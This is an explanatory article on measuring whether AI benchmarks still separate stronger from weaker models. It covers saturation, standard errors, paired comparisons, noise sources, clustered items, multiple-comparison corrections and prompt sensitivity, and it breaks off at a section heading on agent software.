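# How to Measure Whether an AI Benchmark Still Separates Stronger Models from Weaker Ones

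## What it means for a benchmark to separate models

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI models. The tasks can be anything from school arithmetic to law exams to bugs in real software. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, customers consult the scores when they choose one, and some regulators use them too. All three groups take a higher score as a sign of a better model. Whether that inference is reliable depends on the benchmark and the models, and it can become unreliable as models improve.

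Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Most items have an answer key, which is the answer the benchmark's makers consider correct. A grader marks the model's answer. The grader may be a program that checks for an exact match with the key, a suite of tests that runs the model's code, a person, or another AI model. The score is usually the percentage of items that the grader marks right. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchmark" to mean a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The metric matters because the same items can separate more or fewer models when they are scored differently.

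### Counting the pairs that a test separates

Discriminative power is how reliably a benchmark's scores distinguish better models from worse ones within a stated group of models. The idea comes from educational testing, where the term is still rather loose, as Ferrando (2012) notes in *Assessing the discriminating power of item and test scores*. It can mean how small a difference in ability the scores can detect, or how likely it is that an observed difference has the same direction as the real one.

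Research on search engines produced a measure of separation that anyone can compute. Sakai (2006), in *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap*, proposed testing whether each pair of systems in a group differs by more than chance would explain, then counting the pairs that pass. Sakai (2007), in *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, later applied the method to 15 systems, which make 105 pairs. For the tests, Sakai redrew the set of search topics at random 1,000 times to estimate how large a difference the choice of topics alone could produce.

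The choice of scoring rule can considerably affect how many pairs of systems a benchmark separates. *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) applied several rules to the same 58 search systems from a 2005 evaluation. A rule that counts only the first ten results separated 55.5% of the pairs, while one that gives credit for relevant documents down to rank 1,000 separated 76.2%.

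The same count works for AI models. In the invented example below, three small models and three frontier models (the most capable at a given date) take three tests of 100 items each. One of these, the mixed test, combines items of ordinary difficulty with about 35 that are far too hard for any current model.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 31% | 2% | 8% |
| Small 2 | 52% | 3% | 24% |
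| Small 3 | 74% | 3% | 42% |
| Frontier 1 | 96% | 28% | 61% |
| Frontier 2 | 97% | 49% | 63% |
| Frontier 3 | 97% | 71% | 64% |
| Pairs separated, all six models | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Pairs separated, small models only | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pairs separated, frontier models only | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Two models count as separated here when the gap between their scores is more than 1.96 times its standard error, the usual 95% threshold. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, on *n* items, it is roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For the gap between two scores, it is the square root of the sum of the squares of their standard errors. On the easy test, Small 1 and Small 2 are 21 points apart with a standard error of 6.8 points, so they are separated. Frontier 1 and Frontier 2 are one point apart with a standard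 error of 2.6 points, so they are not.

Each of the three tests separates 80% of the pairs among the six models, but the easy and mixed tests don't help someone choose between frontier models, and the hard test doesn't help someone choose between small ones. Nine of the twelve separated pairs in every column compare a small model with a frontier model, which hardly requires a benchmark. Webber and colleagues note the same inflation in search evaluations, where almost every strong system beats almost every very weak one, so including the weak systems raises the figure. A figure for discriminative power therefore means little unless it comes with a list of the models it covers.

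### The group that takes the test

In educational testing this dependence on the group is old news. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, observed that the discriminating power of a test at a given score is always a function of the group tested. Lord also wanted a property of the test alone, and got one by fixing the level of ability in place of the score:

*D* = (rise in expected score per unit of ability) ÷ (standard deviation of scores among people of equal ability)

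The numerator is the signal and the denominator is the noise. Lord showed that when all items are equally good indicators of the ability, *D* is greatest at a chosen ability level if people at that level answer each item correctly half the time.

Suppose a test has to pick one scholarship winner out of 100 candidates. Lord advised writing items that the two best candidates would each get right about half the time, regardless of how the other 98 do, rather than items so hard that only one or two candidates can answer them. The same advice applies to finding out which of two frontier models is better, so the average model's score doesn't matter. Lord's result assumes that nobody can guess the answer. With multiple-choice items, the best separation comes at a higher level of ability than the one where scores are halfway between the guessing rate and 100%.

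Testers also measure how well single items separate test-takers. Item difficulty is the proportion of people who answer the item correctly. Item discrimination is how strongly success on the item goes with overall ability, and testers commonly measure it as the correlation between the item score and the test score. Before computers were common, Fan (1952), in *Note on Construction of an Item Analysis Table*, offered a table for converting the success rates of the top 27% and bottom 27% of test-takers into both figures. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, stress that these classical item statistics depend on the sample of people tested. Similarly, an item that every frontier model solves has no discrimination among frontier models, though it may separate small models very well.

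### How separation disappears

The same difference in ability is harder to detect when scores are near the maximum. Suppose a stronger model has twice the odds of a weaker one of answering each item correctly on a 100-item test. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one should score about 67%, and that gap is 2.4 times its standard error. If the weaker model scores 97%, the stronger one should score about 98.5%, and the gap is only 0.7 times its standard error. Both the gap and its standard error shrink near the maximum, but the gap shrinks faster.

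The bottom of the scale has the same problem, as the small models' results on the hard test show. Lord gives an example in which people at one very low level of ability average 0.3 right answers on a whole test, while people at a distinctly higher level average 0.31. Chance barely changes these scores, but they still can't be used to tell who is more able. The floor can also be above zero. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that random guessing yields 50% in a task with two equally common answers.

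Chance variation can also be larger than the gaps between models, even when scores are far from both the top and the bottom of the scale. Some of this variation comes from which items the benchmark's makers happened to choose (data noise), and some comes from a model answering the same item differently on different tries (prediction noise). On the mixed test, the frontier models span three points, and the standard error of that gap is 6.8 points. With 10,000 items of the same kind instead of 100, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points, and the same three-point gap would be clear. More items would help much less on the easy test, where Frontier 2 and Frontier 3 have identical scores and there may be little difference to detect.

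A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score that a fully capable model could get. Ott and colleagues note that even the best conceivable model might never reach 100%, because some items are labeled incorrectly. If the answer key for the easy test is wrong on three of its hundred items, a model that answers every item correctly scores 97%, and a model can score higher only by repeating the key's mistakes. Headroom is the distance from the best current score to the ceiling. The best current score on the easy test is 97%, so the headroom looks like three points, but it is zero if the key has three wrong answers.

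### Saturation and stagnation

Ott and colleagues conducted the first large survey of benchmark saturation in AI, tracking how the record score changed over time on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. They distinguish three reasons a record might stop rising: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached the benchmark's inherent ceiling, which they call saturation. Loss of interest is a real possibility, since only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time. A flat record is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has stopped working, because it may only mean that nobody has tried to beat the record.

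Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, moved the definition from record scores to the comparison between models. For them a benchmark is saturated when two conditions hold:

1. The top-performing models have scores that are statistically alike.
2. Those scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling.

If the top models score alike but well below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnated. In the toy example, the easy test is saturated for the frontier models and the mixed test is stagnated. Both tests are still useful for the small models, which is why Akhtar and colleagues tie the definition to the best models at a given time.

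The two conditions call for different responses. Stagnation may come from a shared limit of current models, noise, an insensitive test, or flaws in the benchmark, and it can end. In a June 2026 slide deck with the same title as the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) describe how models clustered below the ceiling on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, until a breakthrough separated them. The mixed test would also become informative again as soon as a new kind of model could solve its very hard items. No model can do this for a test whose top scores are already at the true ceiling.

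Saturation is hard to tell from stagnation in practice, because hardly anyone knows a benchmark's true ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in, which lets them compute a saturation index from published scores alone. On that index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks show high or very high saturation. But the best model is then at the "ceiling" by construction, so the second condition is always met, and a tight cluster at 63% can get as high an index as one at 97%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that clustering at a low level should not be read as a solved task. Telling saturation from stagnation requires an independent estimate of the ceiling, which means checking the items.

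### Human level and mastery

Some researchers define saturation as the point where models match human performance. Akhtar and colleagues reject that definition, partly because human baselines are often missing or measured inconsistently, and because models can exceed the human score and still differ from one another. If human experts scored 45% on the hard test, Frontier 2 and Frontier 3 would both be above human level and still be 22 points apart. If experts scored 90% on the mixed test, the frontier models would be far below human level, but the test still could not rank them. A human baseline helps interpret a score, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark separates models.

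Saturation is not always a defect. If every model scores 100% on a well-made test of two-digit addition, it is sensible to conclude that the models can add two-digit numbers. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral for this reason. It becomes a problem when models score alike but still differ in ability, for instance because the test is too small or too narrow to show the differences. High scores alone are not enough to tell which of these has happened. Ott and colleagues recall language benchmarks on which some systems scored above humans, but later analysis found that high-scoring models had often exploited quirks of the test data, a skill that did not carry over to other data.

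### Discriminative power and discriminant validity

A benchmark can separate models well and still mislead, because it may be separating them by the wrong thing. Webber and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that ranks systems by their names, which would be perfectly consistent and highly discriminative but worthless. Whether a test measures the concept its makers intended is a question of validity. One part of validity, discriminant validity, is easily confused with discriminative power because the names are so similar. The term comes from the social sciences, where it dates to Campbell and Fiske in 1959, and it concerns whether tests of *different* concepts give different results, while convergent validity concerns whether tests of the *same* concept agree.

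Desai and colleagues adapted both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and then correlated the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks. Among capability benchmarks, the rankings often agreed as strongly between benchmarks for different concepts as between benchmarks for the same concept. A "reasoning" test and a "knowledge" test may therefore be ranking models by much the same thing. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a question set about social bias, even ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A gap between two models on BBQ may be real but reflect reasoning more than bias.

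A benchmark needs discriminative power before anyone can test its discriminant validity. If the differences between models' scores are no larger than chance would produce, the models' ranking is close to random and will correlate weakly with everything, including other tests of the same concept. Desai and colleagues therefore assessed each benchmark for saturation to check whether its rankings were usable.

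## Finding the smallest difference a benchmark can detect

For the invented tests in the last section, we counted two models as separated when the gap between their scores exceeded 1.96 standard errors. The same calculation gives a real benchmark's minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest gap between two models' scores that we can distinguish from chance. We can estimate it roughly from just the number of items and the general level of the scores, before looking at any particular pair of models.

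### The standard error of a score and of a gap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from the assumption that the items in a benchmark are a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. The quantity of interest is the model's average score *p* over that whole population, and the score on the *n* items at hand is an estimate of it. The result on one item, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent items has that variance divided by *n*, and its square root is the standard error used in the last section:

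SE(A) = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When two models' scores are independent, the variance of the gap between them is the sum of their variances. If the scores are also similar, the standard error of the gap is about √2 × SE(A), where SE(A) is the standard error of one model's score. The smallest significant gap at the 95% level is then about 1.96 × √2 × SE(A).

GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, so the standard error for a model that scores 95% is √(0.95 × 0.05/198), or 1.5 points. The gap between two such models has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the smallest statistically significant gap is 4.3 points, or about nine questions.

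If one model is truly 4.3 points better than another, the observed gap will fall below 4.3 points about half the time, and the benchmark will miss the difference. Miller therefore uses a stricter definition, the smallest true gap that the test would find significant 80% of the time, as does Kotawala (2026) in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. Under this definition, the smallest detectable gap is 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96, or 6.1 points on GPQA Diamond. The figures below use 1.96 unless labeled as 80% power.

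### Comparing models item by item

Treating the two scores as independent wastes information when both models answer the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy ones, both scores go up and the gap between them hardly changes. A paired comparison takes the difference between the models on each item and computes the standard error of the average difference:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B))

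Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' item scores. It is usually positive, because models tend to find the same items hard.

With right-or-wrong marking, only the items on which the models disagree matter. If model A alone solves *b* items and model B alone solves *c*, then the gap divided by its standard error is roughly

*z* ≈ (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)

This is McNemar's test, and a gap is significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied an exact version of it to the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Each entry is a coding agent, meaning a model plus the software that drives it. Among the top thirty entries, neighbors on the leaderboard typically disagreed on 61 bugs, but their totals differed by only one. With 61 disagreements, a gap must be about 16 bugs to be significant,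 and none of the 29 neighboring pairs came close to a significant gap.

The formula needs item-level results, which many developers do not publish. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, looked for a shortcut by collecting millions of item-level results and computing the paired standard error for every pair of models on each benchmark, more than 100,000 pairs in all. On most benchmarks the results lay close to a single curve:

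SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

By this rule, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The paired formula makes them exactly equal when ρ is 0.5 and the two scores are equal, so the rule amounts to assuming that two models' item scores typically have a correlation of about one half.

Kotawala's data support this. Across 40 comparisons between small open models, pairing cut the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15, which implies a correlation of about 0.53. For the middle half of those comparisons, Wang's rule would have been off by roughly 15% or less. But among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-question knowledge test, Kotawala found correlations between neighbors ranging from 0.45 to 0.99. Detecting a 1.7-point gap between two closely correlated models with 80% power required only 778 questions, while detecting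 a 1.9-point gap between two less similar models required 5,786. Wang also reports exceptions, including multiple-choice tests where models score barely above chance. The rule is good enough for planning, but computing the paired standard error directly is better when item-level results are available.

| GPQA Diamond, scores near 95% | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap | True gap found 80% of the time |
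|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.2 points | 4.3 points | 6.1 points |
| Paired, by Wang's rule | 1.5 points | 3.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gaps at the top of the leaderboard are much smaller than this. In autumn 2026 the top entries on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page run by an independent testing company, were GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on one reasoning setting and 96.1% on another, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. First and third place are one point apart, which is two questions. The paired threshold is three times as large. (No whole number of questions out of 198 gives 96.3%, so these scores are presumably averages over several runs, and somewhat more precise than the table assumes.)

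### Data noise and prediction noise

How much averaging over runs helps depends on where the noise comes from. Let *x* be the chance that a model solves a given item on a random try. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single mark into two parts:

total variance = Var(*x*) + E[*x*(1 − *x*)]

Var(*x*) is the data noise, which is large when some items are much easier for the model than others. E[*x*(1 − *x*)] is the prediction noise, which is the variance between tries on the same item, averaged over all items.

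Two models can both score 50% but have different kinds of noise. One might always solve the same half of the items and never the rest, so all of its noise is data noise. The other might have an even chance on every item, so all of its noise is prediction noise. The formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) gives both the same standard error, but running the benchmark again would reduce the noise only for the second model.

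Real models are somewhere in between. In Miller's example, *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Averaging *K* tries per item divides only the prediction variance by *K*. Two tries therefore cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds.

Pairing does the opposite job. It cancels the data noise that two models have in common, but it leaves the prediction noise alone, because one model's luck on a particular try has nothing to do with the other's. Wang shows the effect of each on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that score about 50%:

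| HumanEval comparison | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one try per item | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many tries | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one try per item | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many tries | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang explains this with a simple model in which both AI models have the same chance *x* of solving any given item, and *x* follows a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, which puts most items near 0 or near 1. Half of each AI model's variance is then data noise and half is prediction noise. Pairing removes all of the data noise, which leaves a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) for the gap and hence the rule SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A). Averaging then removes the prediction noise. In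 practice, two AI models never have identical strengths, so some data noise remains.

Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Averaging is therefore particularly useful for comparing close variants of one model. Wang measured only tests with right-or-wrong answers, and warns that results may differ on other kinds of test.

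Miller advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On a true-or-false test where *x*, the chance of a correct answer, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns every chance above one half into a certain success and every chance below it into a certain failure. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, with similar totals. A lower temperature can also change the average score, so the test would no longer measure the model as people use it.

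### What averaging cannot remove

Rerunning a benchmark a hundred times gives a very precise score on those items. That may be enough for a driving theory test with published questions, but most benchmarks are supposed to measure an ability that goes beyond their own items. Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for basing their error bars only on variation between runs. Such error bars leave out data noise and would be zero for a model that always gave the same answers.

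Miller gives an example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, although it assumes scores spread around 50%. Going from one try per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference, at 80% power, from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller takes the paired data variance to be 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8. With the corrected variance, detecting a difference smaller than 5.7 points would require more questions, even with unlimited tries per question.

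If averaging helped as much on GPQA Diamond as it did on HumanEval, the paired threshold would drop from 3.0 points to between 0.8 and 1.5. The one-point gap between first and third place might then be detectable, but the 0.2-point gap between the two settings of GPT-6 Astra would still be too small.

Averaging can also make a trivial difference significant, and even a large gap in average scores doesn't always show which model is more useful. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, with one model having a 60% chance of getting each question right and another having a 61% chance. Enough tries will prove that the second is better, but if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%. In a less artificial example, one model has a 10% chance of solving every problem, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves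 the others. The second has a much higher average, but if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, the first will eventually solve everything while the second stays at 50%.

### Why resolution falls as scores rise

On GPQA Diamond, the unpaired threshold is 9.8 points for models near 50% and 4.3 points for models near 95%. But real gaps between models shrink even faster over that range, as in the last section's example of doubled odds.

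Suppose that a weaker model fails a share *e* of the items and a stronger model fails half as many. The gap is *e*/2. When *e* is small, the variance of each score is approximately its error rate divided by *n*, so the variance of the gap is about 1.5*e*/*n*, and

*z* ≈ (*e*/2)/√(1.5*e*/*n*) ≈ 0.41 × √(*n* × *e*)

The product *n* × *e* is the number of items the weaker model fails. It must be about 23 for *z* to reach 1.96, however long the benchmark is. The table gives the number of items needed, calculated without the approximation for small *e*.

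| Weaker model | Stronger model | Items needed (unpaired) | Items the weaker model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 38 | 15 |
| 80% | 90% | 96 | 19 |
| 90% | 95% | 211 | 21 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 442 | 22 |
| 98% | 99% | 1,133 | 23 |

Halving the error rate is a large improvement at any level. A benchmark of 198 items can just about detect it when the weaker model scores 88%. If the weaker model scores 95%, it fails only ten items, and halving its error rate gives a *z* of about 1.3, which is too low to distinguish the improvement from chance.

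Pairing helps here too, but the weaker model can still fail too few items for the test to detect a difference. In the best case, the stronger model solves everything the weaker one solves plus half of the rest, so every disagreement favors the stronger model. An exact test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 5% level, since six wins out of six has a two-sided probability of 3% under pure chance and five out of five has 6%. The weaker model must therefore fail at least 12 items, and a model at 95% on GPQA Diamond fails only ten.

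### Small sets and near-perfect scores

The factor 1.96 assumes that chance errors follow a normal curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested that assumption on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 items. With 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the items, also contained the true score too rarely.

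The failure is most obvious at the extremes. A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, as if its ability were known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed score and *z* is 1.96. For a score of 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. For 188 out of 198, the normal interval is 91.9% to 98.0%, and the Wilson interval is lower at both ends, at 91.0% to 97.2%.

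Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which first assume that every true score is equally likely, then update that assumption with the results. These intervals did best in the simulations, including those with paired models. They had an advantage in the main simulations, which drew the true scores from the same flat distribution the intervals assume. With other distributions, they still generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

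No fixed number of items makes the normal approximation safe. Wang treats anything above 100 as adequate, and a shortfall of 2.5 percentage points in coverage is arguably tolerable. But for two models near the ceiling, the approximation depends on how many items they disagree on, which can be very few even on a long benchmark. When there are so few disagreements, the exact McNemar test should be used instead of the approximate one. For example, if two models disagree on eight items and one of them wins seven, the approximate test gives *z* = 2.1, which is significant at the 5% level, but the exact test gives a probability of 7%, which is not.

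### Items that share a source

All the formulas so far treat items as independent draws. Many benchmarks put several questions to one text, translate one problem into ten languages, or generate variants from a template. A model that misunderstands the text is likely to get several of its questions wrong at once, so 100 such questions contain less information than 100 unrelated ones. If each source supplies *m* items and the correlation between items from the same source is *r*, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

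design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for related questions, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

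In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of shared templates by drawing many tests from the same pool of arithmetic problems. When each of a test's 100 problems came from its own template, the score varied from test to test with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so the design effect was 7.7, and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. The usual 95% intervals for the ten-template tests were about as wide as before and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

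SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, is much less affected. For tests of 40 tasks, the standard deviation was 7.1 points with tasks chosen at random and 9.0 points with tasks from only two projects. But the standard correction is unreliable with so few sources, because two projects provide little information about how much projects differ. Intervals based on resampling whole projects contained the true score only 53% of the time with two projects, and never with one. Qiu's intervals contained it much more often when the correlation was estimated from earlier results on more sources and used to widen the ordinary interval.

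For comparisons between models, the relevant variation is in the *gap* between their scores from source to source. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as sources, six of the nine neighboring pairs in the top ten lacked 80% power, up from four. For one pair with a gap of 6.6 points, the number of questions needed to establish the gap rose from 432 to 13,621, because the gap came mostly from a few subjects.

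Whether this correction is right depends on what the comparison is for. Qiu ran a similar analysis on MATH-500, grouping problems by subject and difficulty. The spread of scores almost tripled when each test drew on a random selection of groups, but this increase disappeared when every test had the same mix. Kotawala's lower count can therefore be used to decide which model is better on these 14 subjects, in these proportions, while the higher count is for deciding whether the ranking would hold on other subjects.

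### Many comparisons on one leaderboard

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one comparison, but a leaderboard of *K* models has *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. In 19% of the simulations, at least one of the six pairs showed a significant difference.

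The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. In the simulation, this reduced false alarms to 4%. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It tests the *p*-values from smallest to largest, dividing the 5% by the full number of comparisons for the first and by one fewer for each one after that, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. Mandujano Reyes also compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either correction.

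Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it harder to separate models near a benchmark's ceiling. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/45, or about 0.0011. On GPQA Diamond, a model with ten wrong answers scores about 95%, and a perfect model would beat it on all ten items where they disagree. The exact two-sided p-value for that result is 0.0020, which is above the threshold. If each model took the test once, the benchmark would therefore fail to separate them after correction for all 45 comparisons.

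On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found significant differences in 194 of the 435 pairs among the top thirty entries, but in only 41 after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. None of the neighboring pairs was significant even before correction. More questions don't always separate neighboring models. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these tests, compares nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, an older knowledge test. After correction, three of the eight neighboring pairs were still indistinguishable.

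A small benchmark can still separate models if they differ enough and the scoring is fine-grained. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares nine models on about 160 accounting tasks, and 34 of the 36 pairwise gaps remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. This correction is less strict than Bonferroni or Holm. Some gaps of less than four points were significant, although Wang's rule would require up to 7.7 points on 160 items marked right or wrong. The likely reason is the score, Mean Criteria@3, which seems to give credit for each criterion met and average over three runs.

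A leaderboard can show a range of possible ranks for each model instead of a list of significant pairs. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build this range from paired tests with Holm's correction. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the number of models on the leaderboard minus the number that are significantly worse. If two of ten models are significantly better and five are significantly worse, the model ranks between third and fifth. In their simulations with tied models, these ranges contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for ranges from the more familiar method of repeatedly resampling the data and ranking the models again.

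## Measuring noise from test conditions and training runs

The error bars in the last section account for chance variation in which items a benchmark contains and in how a model answers them on a given try. They are calculated as if everything else about the test stayed the same. But two laboratories that run the same benchmark may use different instructions, software and time limits, and each of these can move a score by several points.

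Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds such choices to the variance formula. For a model that takes *N* items under *V* different setups, with *R* tries each, the main terms are

variance of the score ≈ σ²(items)/*N* + σ²(setups)/*V* + σ²(items × setups)/(*N* × *V*) + σ²(tries)/(*N* × *V* × *R*)

A setup is one combination of prompt and software. The third term covers setups that help on some items and hurt on others. Most evaluators use a single setup, so *V* is 1 and adding items doesn't change the second term. Suppose a model's score varies between setups with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the model scores 50% on 500 items, the usual standard error is 2.2 points and the total is 3.0. With 50,000 items, the usual standard error falls to 0.2 points, but the total is still 2.0.

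If a test setup lowers every model's score by the same amount, the gaps between models don't change and the comparison still holds. The benchmark separates models less reliably when the setup suits one model better than another.

### Prompts and answer extraction

Even a simple benchmark has no single standard version. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, lists how four public code libraries run GPQA Diamond. Each has its own prompt template, and the default temperature ranges from 0 to 1. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with the open model gpt-oss and got scores from 74% to 80%. Scores from repeated runs of a single version varied about as much, so the benchmark's 198 questions gave no clear sign that the prompt mattered.

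Messing also found a small effect of prompt wording on MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A fifth prompt, which Messing excluded, left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off before giving an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%, so one fault in collecting answers can matter far more than ordinary differences in wording.

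In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used rougher changes that don't alter the correct answer. They added typos and stray spaces, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, inserted irrelevant context such as a persona, and paraphrased the questions. The table shows how far accuracy fell under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

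| Drop in points | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change causes a smaller drop. But the drops differ a lot from model to model, and those differences can change a ranking. A single change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret because one swap between two close models counts as a new order, and Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. Rerunning the same version would also have swapped some close models.

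Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in most open models' results to prompt changes, and more than a quarter in the commercial models. These figures measure something different from Messing's 2.7%. Romanou and colleagues count every item whose mark flips between versions of the prompt, including flips that would have happened without a prompt change. Messing measures how far the prompt moves the average score, where flips in opposite directions cancel out, so a model can answer individual questions quite differently and still get nearly the same total.

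Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. It cut Claude Opus 4.5's average drop under typos, missing words and extra spaces from 2.8 points to 2.4.

### Access to the model and reasoning effort

An evaluator usually reaches a model through a company that hosts it, and the host can introduce errors. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated replies, and others rejected requests when traffic was heavy. Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer. One host didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting correctly, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

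Reasoning effort is hard to hold constant across models, even when the effort setting works. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models at three effort levels each, and more effort usually raised the pass rate. But some developers offer low, medium and high, while others offer low, high and maximum, and "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning for two models. An evaluator can compare effort levels within one model but has no common scale for comparing them across models.

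Despite the many ways results can diverge, reported scores were close to independent ones when Epoch AI compared them on GPQA Diamond for eight models from eight developers, released between 2023 and 2025. The reported scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch's to 2.8 points above, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Of the seven scores reported by the developers themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference over all seven was 1.1 points.

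The check could catch inflation of roughly 4 to 6 points, but not of one or two. Epoch's standard errors, between 2.0 and 3.2 points, are close to what 198 questions would give by themselves, so they seem to include data noise. But the developers presumably used the same 198 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a difference between their scores and Epoch's.

### Agent software

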